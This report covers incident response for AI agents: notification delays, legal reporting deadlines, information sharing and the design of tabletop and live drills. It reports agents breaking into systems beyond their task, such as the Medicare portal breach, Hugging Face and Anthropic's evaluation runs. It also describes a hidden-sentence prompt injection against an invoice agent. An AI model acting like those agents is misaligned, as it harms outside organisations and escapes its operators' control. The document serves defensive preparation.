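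The Vanguard USA reports that Practice 10 calls for giving the public details as early as feasible where disclosure is appropriate. Users need to know whether to change their passwords, and other operators need to know whether they have the same weakness. Affected parties should normally hear first, because a public announcement can draw attackers to a flaw those parties haven't fixed yet.

An agent can also harm someone without compromising their systems, as when an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police. NIST, NSA and CISA list unauthorised communications with outsiders among their examples of control incidents, but practice 8, as the National Law Review summarises it, may not cover the police department because its systems were not compromised. Operators should still notify the department quickly, because officers might act on the tip.

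### The delays of 2026

The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

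| Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

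The Mitiga co-founder's article in TechRadar puts the delay before notification at 84 days, which is the count from 18 June, the date of the breach in the United States, to 10 September, the date of the email in Australia. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia.

Those two intervals have different remedies. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face incident, so earlier discovery would have required better monitoring in June. Shortening the 29-day interval would have required only a decision to send an email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and said it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary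 hearing on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises immediate notice and regular updates, and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, but said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach. Logs need to be preserved before such an investigation, because they may expire. An organisation that kept its logs for 90 days and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September would have had two days left before the records of the breach expired.

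OpenAI's email went to an address for tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". It explained that a model had used the flaw to read program files and create a test file, and it offered a briefing and evidence. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email and four more days to confirm the flaw. Senior officials, including the prime minister's office, heard nine days after the email. A notice should open by stating that an intrusion has occurred, and the sender should phone if nobody acknowledges it within a few hours.

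Organisations can make it easier for people to report problems to them. When a researcher tried to report the CISA keys exposed on GitHub in May, nine emails went unanswered before a reporter's enquiry alerted the agency. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes that failure and the advice that CISA and four allied agencies published in July. The agencies recommend a `security.txt` file, which lists security contacts in a standard place on a website, and a reporting channel separate from customer support. They also suggest acknowledging a report within two or three business days. Services Australia would have met that target. That response time is reasonable for a flaw nobody has used but much too slow for an intrusion.

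The other two well-known delays are less well documented, because the Mitiga co-founder gives only totals. The 72 days for the Philadelphia tip run until it was detected, around 28 September, and don't include the time it then took to tell the police. He also writes that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. That total could include months before Google knew of the breaches, months of investigation, or both, so it can't be compared with either part of the Medicare delay.

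### The legal deadlines

Under the main laws, notification deadlines run from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident or classifies it, not from when the incident happens. Under such a rule, the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach would not have counted, but most of the following 29 days would have.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
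| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), articles 33 and 34 | The organisation that decides how and why it uses personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness; for the people affected, without undue delay if the risk is high | Data protection authority; the people affected |
| NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, article 23 | Essential and important organisations in sectors such as energy and health | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | National response team or authority |
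| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), article 19 | EU banks and other financial firms | A major technology incident | 4 hours from classifying it as major and at most 24 hours from awareness; an update 72 hours after the first notice; a final report a month after the update | Financial supervisor |
| EU AI Act, article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
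| EU AI Act, article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident linked to the system | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Critical infrastructure companies, once the rule is final | A significant incident; a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | CISA |
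| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | New York State |

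Some of these rules are still changing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and requiring a report to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so a company should check the current text before putting a deadline in its playbook. In the United States, CISA has yet to decide which companies CIRCIA will cover. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises companies to prepare now, because the law fixes many of the reporting terms and CISA is unlikely to depart from them. Other federal duties will continue alongside CIRCIA. Defence contractors with security clearance already have 72 hours to report to the Department of War, and listed companies have four business days to disclose an incident after deciding that it is material. A Senate bill would also give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report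 security incidents.

#### Whether the Omnibus postponed article 73

The EU's Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Commentators disagree on whether article 73, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, was also postponed.

The disagreement probably comes from the structure of the Act. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. Article 73 is in Chapter IX. If the final law kept that wording, it did not formally postpone Article 73. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Chapter III and was postponed, so Article 73 would cover hardly any systems until December 2027.

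On that reading, "postponed" is the wrong word for what the text does, though it roughly describes the effect. A provider that might have such a system should have its lawyers check the final wording of article 113, which sets the dates, because the Commission's proposal or a summary of the Omnibus is not enough to be sure.

### The invoice agent at an EU bank

Suppose an EU bank uses the invoice agent to pay its own suppliers, and the events of 3 November happen as described earlier. The bank rents the model and runs the harness itself.

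DORA requires the bank to record the incident but to report it only if it is major. The criteria include the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption and losses above €100,000. One held payment of about $8,000 is far from meeting these. But malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data loss can make an incident major even without a large financial loss. Here the attacker never logged in to anything and only sent an email that the agent obeyed. The bank's lawyers should settle with the supervisor, before an incident occurs, whether that counts as unauthorised access.

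**NIS2** adds no separate report, because DORA's reporting rules take its place for banks.

**The GDPR** applies if the supplier is a sole trader, because the account number is then personal data. The agent altered it without authority, but no other run read the false note and no money moved, so the risk to the supplier was low. The bank would document the breach and its reasoning but would probably not have to notify anyone. If the supplier is a limited company, its account number is generally not personal data.

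**The AI Act** requires no report. The bank may count as the agent's provider, because it built the agent for its own use, but paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 55 requires reports only from the company that supplies the model, and only for serious incidents such as deaths, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

**SB 53 and the RAISE Act** apply to developers of frontier models, so renting one creates no duty for the bank.

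The bank should still make two calls that none of these laws requires. The first is to the supplier, which needs to know that someone is sending false instructions with its invoices, possibly from its own mailbox. The second is to the bank that holds the account ending 7731, which may be able to freeze the account before another victim pays.

#### If the mailbox had leaked

Now suppose the hidden sentence had made the agent forward the whole mailbox to the attacker. The incident commander learns this at 10:50 UTC on 3 November, and the bank classifies the incident as major at 13:00. If it uses all the time it has, the deadlines are:

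- **3 November, 17:00:** first notice under DORA
- **6 November, 10:50:** notice to the data protection authority under the GDPR
- **6 November, 17:00:** update under DORA
- **6 December:** final report under DORA

Delaying the classification wouldn't gain the bank much, because the first notice is due by 10:50 on 4 November in any case. If the emails contain enough personal and bank details to commit fraud, the bank also has to tell the people affected without undue delay.

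The first notice is therefore due within hours, when the team may still be reading logs. In Help Net Security's *Navigating SEC, NIS2, and DORA incident disclosure timelines under pressure* (2026), Rick Goud of the data security company Kiteworks describes a similar case, in which three regulators' deadlines start running before the team can confirm that data has left. He warns that disclosing too early can cause a second problem, and recommends basing every notice on one reliable audit trail. DORA's staged reports help because the bank can state what it knows on the first day and correct it later. One person should keep the timeline and check every notice against it, or the supervisor and the data protection authority may receive different counts of affected suppliers.

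### Sharing incidents and near-misses voluntarily

Most AI-specific reporting duties fall on developers and on providers of high-risk systems. An ordinary deployer reports under older laws, where the duty to report depends on whether the incident involved personal data, disruption or financial loss. If an agent at the bank tried to get around its restrictions and a control stopped it, the bank might not have to report the attempt to anyone, although other companies using the same agent would want to know about it.

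One reason to share such events is that a single organisation often sees only part of a pattern. An opinion article, SC Media's *One report, many missions*, gives the example of one company noticing unusual logins, another finding malware and a third suffering an outage, where the common cause becomes visible only when someone combines the reports. The Mitiga co-founder also urges deployers to publish their own near-misses, because a lab can see what its agent called, but only the organisation receiving the call can see what it did.

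Few have measured whether sharing accounts of agent incidents prevents repeats. The Medicare case offers some evidence that it does, because OpenAI found that breach only when an incident elsewhere prompted it to search its old records. Other labs that read about an incident can run the same kind of search, but only if the account includes enough technical detail to search for, which press statements usually lack.

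#### What makes companies hesitate

A company may fear that its report will become evidence against it. *One report, many missions* argues that if a company files a proper report with CISA, the way the government then shares that report should not expose the company to extra liability. This protection would help with regulators, but it wouldn't stop a customer from suing over the incident itself.

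Lawyers often protect an investigation through privilege, which keeps certain communications with counsel out of court. The October guidance doesn't address privilege, so the National Law Review suggests running investigations and after-action reports under counsel's direction where appropriate. Mondaq likewise recommends involving lawyers when the company first assesses an event. Preserving privilege can conflict with practice 8, because a company may lose the protection for a document when it sends it to an outsider. The simplest answer is to write a factual timeline for the affected parties and keep the lawyers' view of who was at fault in a separate, private document. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the company would gain little by withholding the timeline.

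Notification also raises confidentiality concerns, because a transcript can contain private data and the bank's contracts may restrict what it can disclose about its model provider.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sharply distinguishes continuous sharing among peers from formal reports to an authority. In its slides for NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it warns against sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger reporting duties, which would give companies a reason to share less. It also warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Its members are the companies that would have to meet those deadlines, and after the Medicare breach one of them concluded that partial information was better than waiting. A short first notice followed by a full report would provide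 early information and still leave time for thorough analysis.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) goes much further than voluntary sharing. It proposes that developers write a "national security case", a set of claims about why a frontier system is safe to deploy, and notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakens one of those claims. This would make many near-misses reportable, but it would also produce many reports of small events, and the agency would need enough staff to read them.

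#### Where a deployer can report

CISA accepts voluntary reports from any organisation through an online form. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) reports that the form takes an estimated 30 minutes, including time to gather the information, and doesn't require an account. In November CISA revised it to use terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that analysts can compare reports more easily. The form covers malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques and insider threats. None of these quite describes an agent that exceeded its task unprompted, so an organisation reporting one would have to explain that in the text. Participants in NIST's May workshop asked for common formats for documenting and reporting AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov, and NIST plans to examine what AI-specific reports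 should contain.

The bank could share the invoice incident even though it doesn't meet the October definition of a control near-miss, which excludes prompt injection. DORA lets banks voluntarily tell their supervisor about significant cyber threats, and many banks belong to a sector group that exchanges warnings. A useful warning would include the wording of the hidden sentence, its placement in white text below the signature, the sender's address and the account ending 7731. It wouldn't need the supplier's name or any other email. Another bank could then search its agents' saved contexts for the same sentence that afternoon.

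## Tabletop and live drills

OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unnoticed at Services Australia for almost 36 hours. Any organisation can check for the same weakness by sending a harmless test report to its own published address and timing the reply. In Practice 2 of the October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to run exercises of this kind, with drills and simulations covering detection, response, recovery and reporting.

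In a tabletop exercise, a team talks through its response to a scenario that unfolds in stages. In a live drill, the team operates the real detection, shutdown and recovery controls while someone times the response. Tabletops are better for finding problems with decisions, such as two managers who each think the other has the authority to stop the agent. Technical faults, such as a token that still works after being revoked, are easier to find in a live drill. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security testing company AttackIQ, recommends starting with a tabletop to settle responsibilities and then testing the agreed response in practice.

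### How to build a tabletop exercise

The organiser starts with an objective specific enough that the team could fail to meet it, such as "Hold a suspicious payment before the 17:00 transfer while the agent's owner is away" rather than "Test our incident response". FedScoop advises participants to agree on the criteria for success beforehand, because one team may be satisfied with an alert while another expects containment.

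In *Preparing IR for AI Incidents*, a set of slides for security practitioners, Johansen suggests using a one-hour "premortem" to choose the scenario. Participants read the response plan, imagine that an incident has already happened and look for where the plan would have failed. They then rank those failures by potential impact, and the organiser builds an exercise around the worst ones.

The people who would make the decisions in a real incident should take part. Johansen adds developers, machine-learning engineers and data scientists to the usual group of lawyers, communications staff, executives and IT. For the invoice agent, the drill needs the incident commander, the analyst on call, the platform engineer, a lawyer, and one person each from accounts payable and purchasing. Their deputies should take a turn too, since an incident may happen while the regular staff are on holiday.

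A facilitator reveals the events one at a time and keeps the discussion moving. The facilitator also has to question easy answers. If someone says "we'd revoke the token", the facilitator asks who would do it, from which account, and where that person would find the instructions at night. The facilitator should not be someone whose own decisions are being tested.

An observer records each decision, who made it and when, and which document they relied on. The observer also notes answers given from memory, even correct ones, because the person who remembered may be absent next time. If the team can't reach anyone with the authority to act, the observer records that as a finding.

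After the exercise, every finding needs a corrective action with an owner, a deadline and a test. For example, the payments team leader might have until 30 November to list the suppliers that would stop deliveries over a late payment. The incident commander could test this at the next exercise by asking for the list while everyone from accounts payable is out of the room. FedScoop points out that closing a ticket shows only that someone did the work, so the team has to repeat the test to find out whether the problem is fixed.

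### Published exercises and their results

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play exercise about a fictional AI system. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The exercise is meant to get people to prepare for AI failures, according to In-Q-Tel's slides for NIST's May workshop, *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026).

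Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and the plan should cover what to do with the system in the meantime. This is a good subject for an exercise, because teams tend to rehearse only the first hour of an incident. The slides list nine topics for a response policy, including when to keep watching a misbehaving system and when to intervene.

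The slides give no results from the exercise. In *Finding Deepfakes*, Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues describe using the exercise to teach military and national security professionals, drawing on reflections from students and teachers. They conclude that an AI tool's limitations can erode trust in intelligence products, and that its failures are systemic problems with social and operational consequences, not just technical bugs. Reflections are useful for improving an exercise, but they don't measure whether participants would respond better afterwards.

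CISA held the US government's first AI incident exercise with private companies in June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through an attack on an AI-enabled system, CISA announced the next day. The main purpose was to practise sharing information between companies and government. The published scenario included AI-assisted phishing and an employee tricked into downloading a malicious generative model, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy. Participants told Axios that such an incident would need a different playbook from a typical hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024).

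A second exercise later that year, hosted by Scale AI, tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025 and credits about 150 specialists from the two exercises with shaping it. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* web page gives only the objectives and the first scenario, not how well the participants responded. The exercises dealt mainly with cooperation between organisations, so a company can learn little from them about stopping its own agent.

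In July 2025, the policy research institute RAND studied how to prepare for a more extreme case, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, 2025). RAND examined policies and safeguards but did not run an exercise. It found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation protocols, train with them regularly and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures.

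Less than a year later, an incident at OpenAI supported the finding about thresholds. On-call staff found agents using an unauthorised message board and advised that the run could continue. A tabletop exercise based on such an alert would at least have made the company decide beforehand whom to notify. The October guidance now tells operators to set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, although NIST, NSA and CISA also list severity scores as an area for future work.

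### A 90-minute exercise for the invoice agent

This exercise uses the invoice agent as it was before 3 November, except that an outside vendor hosts the payment system and keeps its logs. The scenario starts on a Thursday afternoon, 80 minutes before the daily transfer to the bank. The facilitator spends five minutes on the rules, gives each event 12 minutes and reserves the last 13 minutes for corrective actions.

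| Minute | Scenario time | Event | Decision | Answer that shows a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15:40 | The destination rule fires on an $8,000 payment to a new account | Whether to hold the payment, and who may do it | "I'd check with accounts payable first" |
| 17 | 15:50 | The head of accounts payable is on a flight, and the deputy doesn't answer | Who else can say what a shutdown would cost | "We'd keep calling them" |
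| 29 | 16:05 | A search finds two more emails with hidden instructions, one to raise an amount and one to pay an invoice twice | Whether to pause all new runs | "We'd delete the emails and carry on" or "we'd unplug the server" |
| 41 | 16:15 | Purchasing refuses the shutdown, because a parts supplier will stop deliveries tomorrow unless its money leaves today | Who can overrule purchasing, and whether to make an exception | "We'd leave the agent on until 17:00" |
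| 53 | 16:30 | The vendor reports that someone used the agent's payment token from an unfamiliar server, but says the logs will take two working days | Whether to revoke the token and what to do with the queue | "We'd wait for the logs" |
| 65 | 09:00 on Friday | About 14,000 invoices are waiting, and the finance director wants the agent back | What has to be true before a restart | "The emails are gone, so it's safe" |

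The first event should be easy, because the company's one-page policy lets the analyst hold any payment without asking permission. An analyst who asks anyway either doesn't know the policy or doesn't trust it.

The second event tests whether the company depends on one person's knowledge. The incident commander has the authority to stop the agent, but normally relies on the agent's owner to estimate how much that would hurt the business. If nobody else can make that estimate, the inventory needs more detail. The commander should also be willing to decide without a good estimate, and the observer should note how long the decision takes.

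By the third event, the attacker has tried three different things, so there may be more emails that the search missed. Pausing all new runs is now reasonable. Unplugging the server would leave the tokens valid and the false payment in the queue.

Purchasing has a legitimate concern in the fourth event. A good answer is to keep the agent paused while a clerk phones the parts supplier at the number in the database and pays that one invoice by hand. Purchasing can appeal to the finance director, but the agent stays paused until the director decides. If the team spends all 12 minutes arguing about who is senior, the company has no agreed rule.

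The fifth event is the hardest. The commander should revoke the token immediately and ask the vendor to block the agent's account. The queue may still contain payments the thief requested. A strong team will realise that it can sort them without the vendor's logs, because the harness recorded every payment the agent requested. A script can release queued payments that match both a recorded tool call and the account in the supplier database, and hold the rest. The team still needs the vendor's logs to find out what else the thief did, so the lawyer should be able to say what the vendor promised in the contract and whom to call after hours.

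In the last event, a good team asks for clean memory, new credentials, tested controls and a named person to accept the remaining risk, as it would before any return to service. In the last few minutes, the facilitator can ask who will warn the affected suppliers and whether any legal reporting deadline has started.

The company should also run a version without an attacker, because a team that only rehearses attacks will look for an attacker every time. Brennen cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents in which 95% were unintentional. The incidents date from 1988 to 2021 and all appeared in public media, so the percentage may not apply to today's agents. In the version without an attacker, the search at 16:05 finds no hidden instruction in anything the agent read. The team then has to decide whether to pause other agents that use the same model version.

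### Live drills, from small to large

Four measures cover most live drills. The team should take the times from the receiving systems' logs where possible.

- **Time to detect:** from the first test action to the moment a person opens the alert.
- **Time to contain:** from then until the last system refuses the agent.
- **Actions completed after the alert:** the number of calls the receiving systems accepted after the monitor raised it.
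- **Completeness of the reconstruction:** the share of the test actions that investigators find in the logs without seeing the script.

It makes sense to start small. If the company can't reliably revoke one credential, a drill with several agents is both premature and riskier.

| Drill | Set-up | Safety limit | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | An email from a test address contains a hidden sentence telling the agent to save the word "heron" to memory | The sentence mentions no supplier or payment, and the test entry expires after an hour | Time to detect; whether the agent obeyed |
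| Canary | Someone outside the on-call team tries the fake payment system password | The password opens nothing | Time to detect, including at a weekend |
| Credential revocation | A test identity with the same settings as the agent's requests a harmless record from each service every three seconds, and an engineer revokes its access | It can read only test records, and no other software uses it | Time to contain for each service; calls accepted after the alert |
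| Shutdown with sub-agents | A test agent starts five sub-agents, each of which adds a numbered line to a file every three seconds, and schedules a later job | A closed network, no live credentials, and test credentials that expire within an hour | Time to contain; lines written after the alert; whether the job still runs |
| Restoration | The facilitator plants ten false entries in a copy of the memory store, and the team rebuilds it | The copy has no connection to the live agent | Time to restore; false entries left; genuine entries lost |
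| Replay | The team sends recorded tool calls from an earlier incident to the rebuilt system, and other staff reconstruct the events from its logs | Test versions of the mailbox and payment system that can't contact anyone outside | False calls refused; completeness of the reconstruction |

In the first drill, the agent may ignore the hidden sentence. That is a good result for the model, but it doesn't test the monitors that should detect an agent obeying such a sentence. The team can test those monitors by submitting the memory entry directly as a tool call.

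The canary drill takes little enough effort to repeat at awkward times. At Hugging Face, alerts fired over a weekend without paging anyone, and a test on a Saturday night could have revealed the problem. CISA's first detailed guide to decoys recommends placing realistic decoys near resources an intruder would value, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Cyber Decoy Guidance for Critical Infrastructure*. The drill should use a real canary in its normal location, because one set up for the test might be better monitored.

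Suppose the revocation drill gives times of five seconds for the supplier database, 20 seconds for the mailbox, two minutes for the model provider and 48 minutes for the payment system. The time to contain is the longest of these, 48 minutes, during which the payment system accepts 960 calls. Reporting the average, about 13 minutes, would hide that delay. The payment system probably takes so long because it doesn't check for revocation.

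The invoice agent has no sub-agents, so its company would need the shutdown drill only for other agents. Suppose the first stop command misses one of five sub-agents, which stops after four minutes, while the other four stop after 30 seconds. The file then has 120 lines written after the alert, 80 of them from the missed sub-agent, which the team can identify from the line numbers. The engineer should also leave the scheduled job's start time in place and check the file again after that time.

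To score the reconstruction, the facilitator keeps a sealed list of the test agent's actions. If the list has 12 actions and the investigators find 11, the reconstruction is 92% complete. The facilitator should separately count reported actions that never took place, because a team could otherwise get a perfect score by guessing freely.

People respond faster when they know a drill is coming, so some drills should be unannounced. At least one person on duty has to know about each drill, watch it throughout and be able to end it. That person also checks that every alert is part of the script. If one isn't, the drill stops and the team treats the alert as real.

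### Keeping a drill within its limits

A badly isolated test can cause the kind of incident it was meant to prepare for. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes six runs in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

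The prompts had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. The models' task was to break into fictional targets, so when they reached real systems, they at first assumed these were part of the exercise. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website.

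Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and notified the organisations on 27 July. By the time of the announcement it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The open connection supports that view, but one model continued after recognising that its target was real, so better isolation wouldn't have fixed everything.

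Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who watched 20 runs before approving the environment would have had less than a 0.1% chance of seeing one of the six, assuming they occurred at random. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine would probably have exposed the fault within a minute. A company should test the boundary directly rather than assume it works because earlier agents stayed inside it.

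Anthropic names three measures that might have prevented the incidents or exposed them sooner: checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the logs in real time, and telling the model clearly which systems were in scope. A company can apply all three to its own drills. It can also give fictional organisations addresses ending in ".test" or ".invalid", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. The prompt should tell the agent to stop if it encounters a system not listed as in scope, and should not claim that everything the agent can reach is part of a simulation.

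Agents are particularly risky testers because they may find routes the organiser overlooked. NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before deployment, but to use AI systems only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems. None of the six drills above needs an agent as the attacker, since a person or a short script can carry out the attacks with much less risk.

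### What twenty successful shutdowns prove

Suppose an engineer runs the shutdown drill 20 times and every agent stops within the time limit. The chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)^20, where p is the true failure rate. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce 20 successes only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

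The shutdown could therefore still fail about one time in seven. The result is much better than no test, but it is weak evidence that the shutdown "works".

| Successful trials, with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If one of the 20 trials fails, the limit rises to about 22%. Fixing the fault changes the system, so the engineer has to restart the count at zero rather than drop the failure and keep the earlier successes.

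Software can run 299 trials of the shutdown mechanism overnight if each takes a minute or two, but nobody will answer 299 test alerts attentively. The company should therefore test the mechanism and the staff separately, with hundreds of automated trials for the mechanism and perhaps one unannounced drill a month for the staff. A year of these drills will leave a lot of uncertainty, since twelve successes in twelve months still allow a failure rate of up to 22%.

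The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble a real incident. Twenty shutdowns on a quiet day, with the same engineer and an idle authorisation server, are weak evidence of how a shutdown would go at month-end, when the server is busy. Trials are more useful if they vary the time, the workload, the person on call and the stage of the agent's run. Even then, the result applies only to ordinary conditions, not to cases where an agent or attacker is trying to prevent the shutdown.

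A passed drill also becomes less relevant as the system changes. Johansen suggests a quarterly review in which responders ask whether anyone has used the response plan in the past 90 days and whether the organisation has adopted new AI tools. For the invoice agent, the planted instruction is worth repeating when the model version changes, and the revocation drill when any of its four credentials changes.

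### CISA's tests at two organisations

CISA's red team, a group that simulates attackers, tested two organisations at their request and published the results in August 2026. CISA did not name the organisations, but one was in the government sector and the other in the water sector (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt*). Although the tests were on ordinary computer networks, not AI agents, they are the clearest recent example of live tests finding faults in a response.

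At the government organisation, the red team broke into several workstations and then reached sensitive business systems and cloud services. Its activity triggered alerts, but these were among thousands of false ones, many graded as more serious. Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that staff reviewed some of the genuine alerts but couldn't work out who owned the system involved or what it was for, so they recorded the activity as a false positive.

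The organisation also had several security centres with different detection tools, and staff at each centre could not see what the others had detected. The analysts had no written procedure for escalation, so they waited when unsure. The organisation learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it. The red team had been reading the security staff's email to see whether anyone had noticed, which shows why responders need a separate communication channel.

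Staff at the water organisation quarantined the first three workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The invoice agent would start about 28, 140 and 280 more runs in those times. To continue the test, the red team had to ask insiders for access to another machine. From there it reached sensitive systems and cloud services before defenders detected it again and isolated a machine that led to the industrial network. These results support both of the headlines from Starks and Paganini, which seem to disagree, one saying that the water sector passed and the other that CISA fully compromised both organisations. The staff stopped the intrusion from outside but did less well against an intruder who already had access, which is closer to an agent compromise because an agent has valid access from the start.

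Neither organisation had a process for revoking stolen access and refresh tokens. A timed revocation drill would have exposed this immediately. Both also lacked a Microsoft control that restricts how programs, rather than people, can log in. Agents log in as programs, so an organisation without this control could do little to limit where an agent's stolen credentials are used.

Two cases can't show what caused the difference, though commentators have drawn conclusions about it. A strategist at the security company Sysdig says in IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* that the difference "had nothing to do with tools or maturity", and credits the water organisation's approach to baselines and to sorting alerts. That approach may well have helped, but the organisations differed in several other ways, including how many security centres they had and whether those centres shared information.

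More than one organisation has had these faults. In an earlier assessment of a US federal agency, CISA (2024) found poor log collection and analysis, and decentralised teams held back by bureaucratic processes. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that the 2026 lessons also include improving baselines and reducing friction between teams. An organisation could pass an audit with such faults, because they appear only when an analyst has an ambiguous alert and has to find someone to act on it.

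### Whether drills improve later responses

There is little evidence that drills improve the response to a later incident. For AI agents, there seems to be no published comparison of organisations that drill with those that don't. The companies that took part in CISA's first exercise praised it the day after, before they could have known whether it helped. The FedScoop article gives sensible advice on designing drills but no data on results, and its author's company sells testing.

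CISA's tests show that live exercises can find faults, but not that practice improves incident response. The accounts of the tests don't include how often the water organisation had practised or whether either organisation did better when tested again. The fast quarantine may have come from regular drills, experienced staff, well-tuned alerts or all of these.

A simple comparison of breach records would not show whether drills help, because organisations that drill often probably also have more security staff and better tools, and may detect and report more incidents as a result. A large company could get better evidence from its own teams. If 20 teams run agents, the company could choose ten at random to practise in spring and leave the other ten until autumn. In summer, it would give all 20 the same unannounced test, then compare how long the two groups took to contain the agent and how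 many actions the agent completed after the alert. This would still measure performance in a test, but it would separate the effect of practice from differences between the teams.

Live drills are worth running because they reveal faults that an attacker could exploit. If the payment system accepts a revoked token during a drill, it will also accept one from a thief until somebody fixes it. Tabletops are harder to justify because they record what people say they would do, and people may act differently in a real emergency. A company with little time should use one tabletop to find out who makes decisions during an incident, and spend the rest of its time on live drills.
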